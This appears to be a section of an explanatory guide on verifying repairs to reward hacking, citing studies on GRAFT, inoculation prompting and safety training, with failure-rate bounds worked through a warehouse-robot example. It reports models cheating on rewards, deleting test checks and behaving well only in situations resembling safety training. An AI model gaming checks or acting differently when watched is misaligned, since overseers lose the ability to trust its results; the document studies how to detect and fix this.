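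Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say in their own summary in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. They deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT often reduced performance on the intended task. In a version of the puzzle where only half the prompts allowed cheating, *inoculation prompting*, which gives the model an extra instruction during training and removes it afterwards, did as well as GRAFT.

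GRAFT also leaves the faulty reward in place. In one version of a number-sorting task, the prompts contained only a subtle clue about whether cheating would be rewarded. The model tried to cheat on every prompt, which kept it from learning to sort, and GRAFT could not overcome this. A penalty on detected hacks did slightly better, and the researchers note that with a stronger monitor, a large enough change to the reward could fix the problem. The hacks could presumably also return if a developer removed the discard set and continued ordinary training on the same reward.

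### Checking the repair

The tester should first repeat the trials from before the repair, with the same saved states, the same random numbers where possible, and the same definition of the behaviour. Some of these states should not have been used in the repair. The tester should also measure success at the intended task, because the circling would also disappear if the robot no longer reached the dock.

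The trials need a measure of failure that was not used in the repair. A monitor that both sets the penalty and counts the failures will miss the forms of the behaviour that the penalty encouraged. Ward and colleagues found the deleted checks because they ran each solution through a second test that the model could not edit. For the warehouse robot, timing each delivery would reveal driving back and forth as well as circling. Reading a sample of ordinary rollouts also helps, since a new failure may not fit any existing definition.

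A model can also learn to apply a repair only in certain situations. Baum argues that a model which can tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. In an experiment at Anthropic that fits this argument, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) used prompts resembling ordinary chats to give safety training to a model that had learned to hack its coding tasks. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Tests of a repair should therefore include situations that look unlike its training data.

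The tester should then search the repaired policy for failures again. A predictor trained on the old failures will mostly pick situations that the repair has already covered, so the tester should retrain it on policy versions saved during the repair. This search should have at least as many runs as the one that found the original failures. Finding no failures is encouraging, but does not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

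In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception. The agents aimed to improve scores on public benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best methods more broadly, on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also checked that the models had largely kept their general abilities.

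Finally, the tester needs an upper bound on the remaining failure rate. By the $3/n$ rule, 99 clean tasks are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, so GRAFT's perfect score on the programming tasks does not rule out rare hacks. The 95% upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two.

Testing the rare situation separately makes the bound much tighter. Suppose the repaired robot makes 1,000 clean deliveries with a forklift at the dock, from starts drawn as they would occur in normal use. Its failure rate there is then at most 0.3%. Forklifts are present in only 0.3% of runs, so they add at most nine failures per million. Another 10,000 clean runs without a forklift limit the rest to about three per 10,000. The total is about 3.1 per 10,000, roughly a tenth of the original rate. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

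These calculations assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance and tested only one repair. If an engineer tries five repairs that each leave the failure rate at three per thousand, the chance that at least one of them passes 1,000 runs without a failure is about 22%, so a repair that passes needs to be tested again on a fresh set of runs.

The bound also applies only to the version tested. Anthropic notes in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the policy is trained again, the tester should repeat the trials from the saved states. These trials take far fewer runs than re-estimating the rate in ordinary use.
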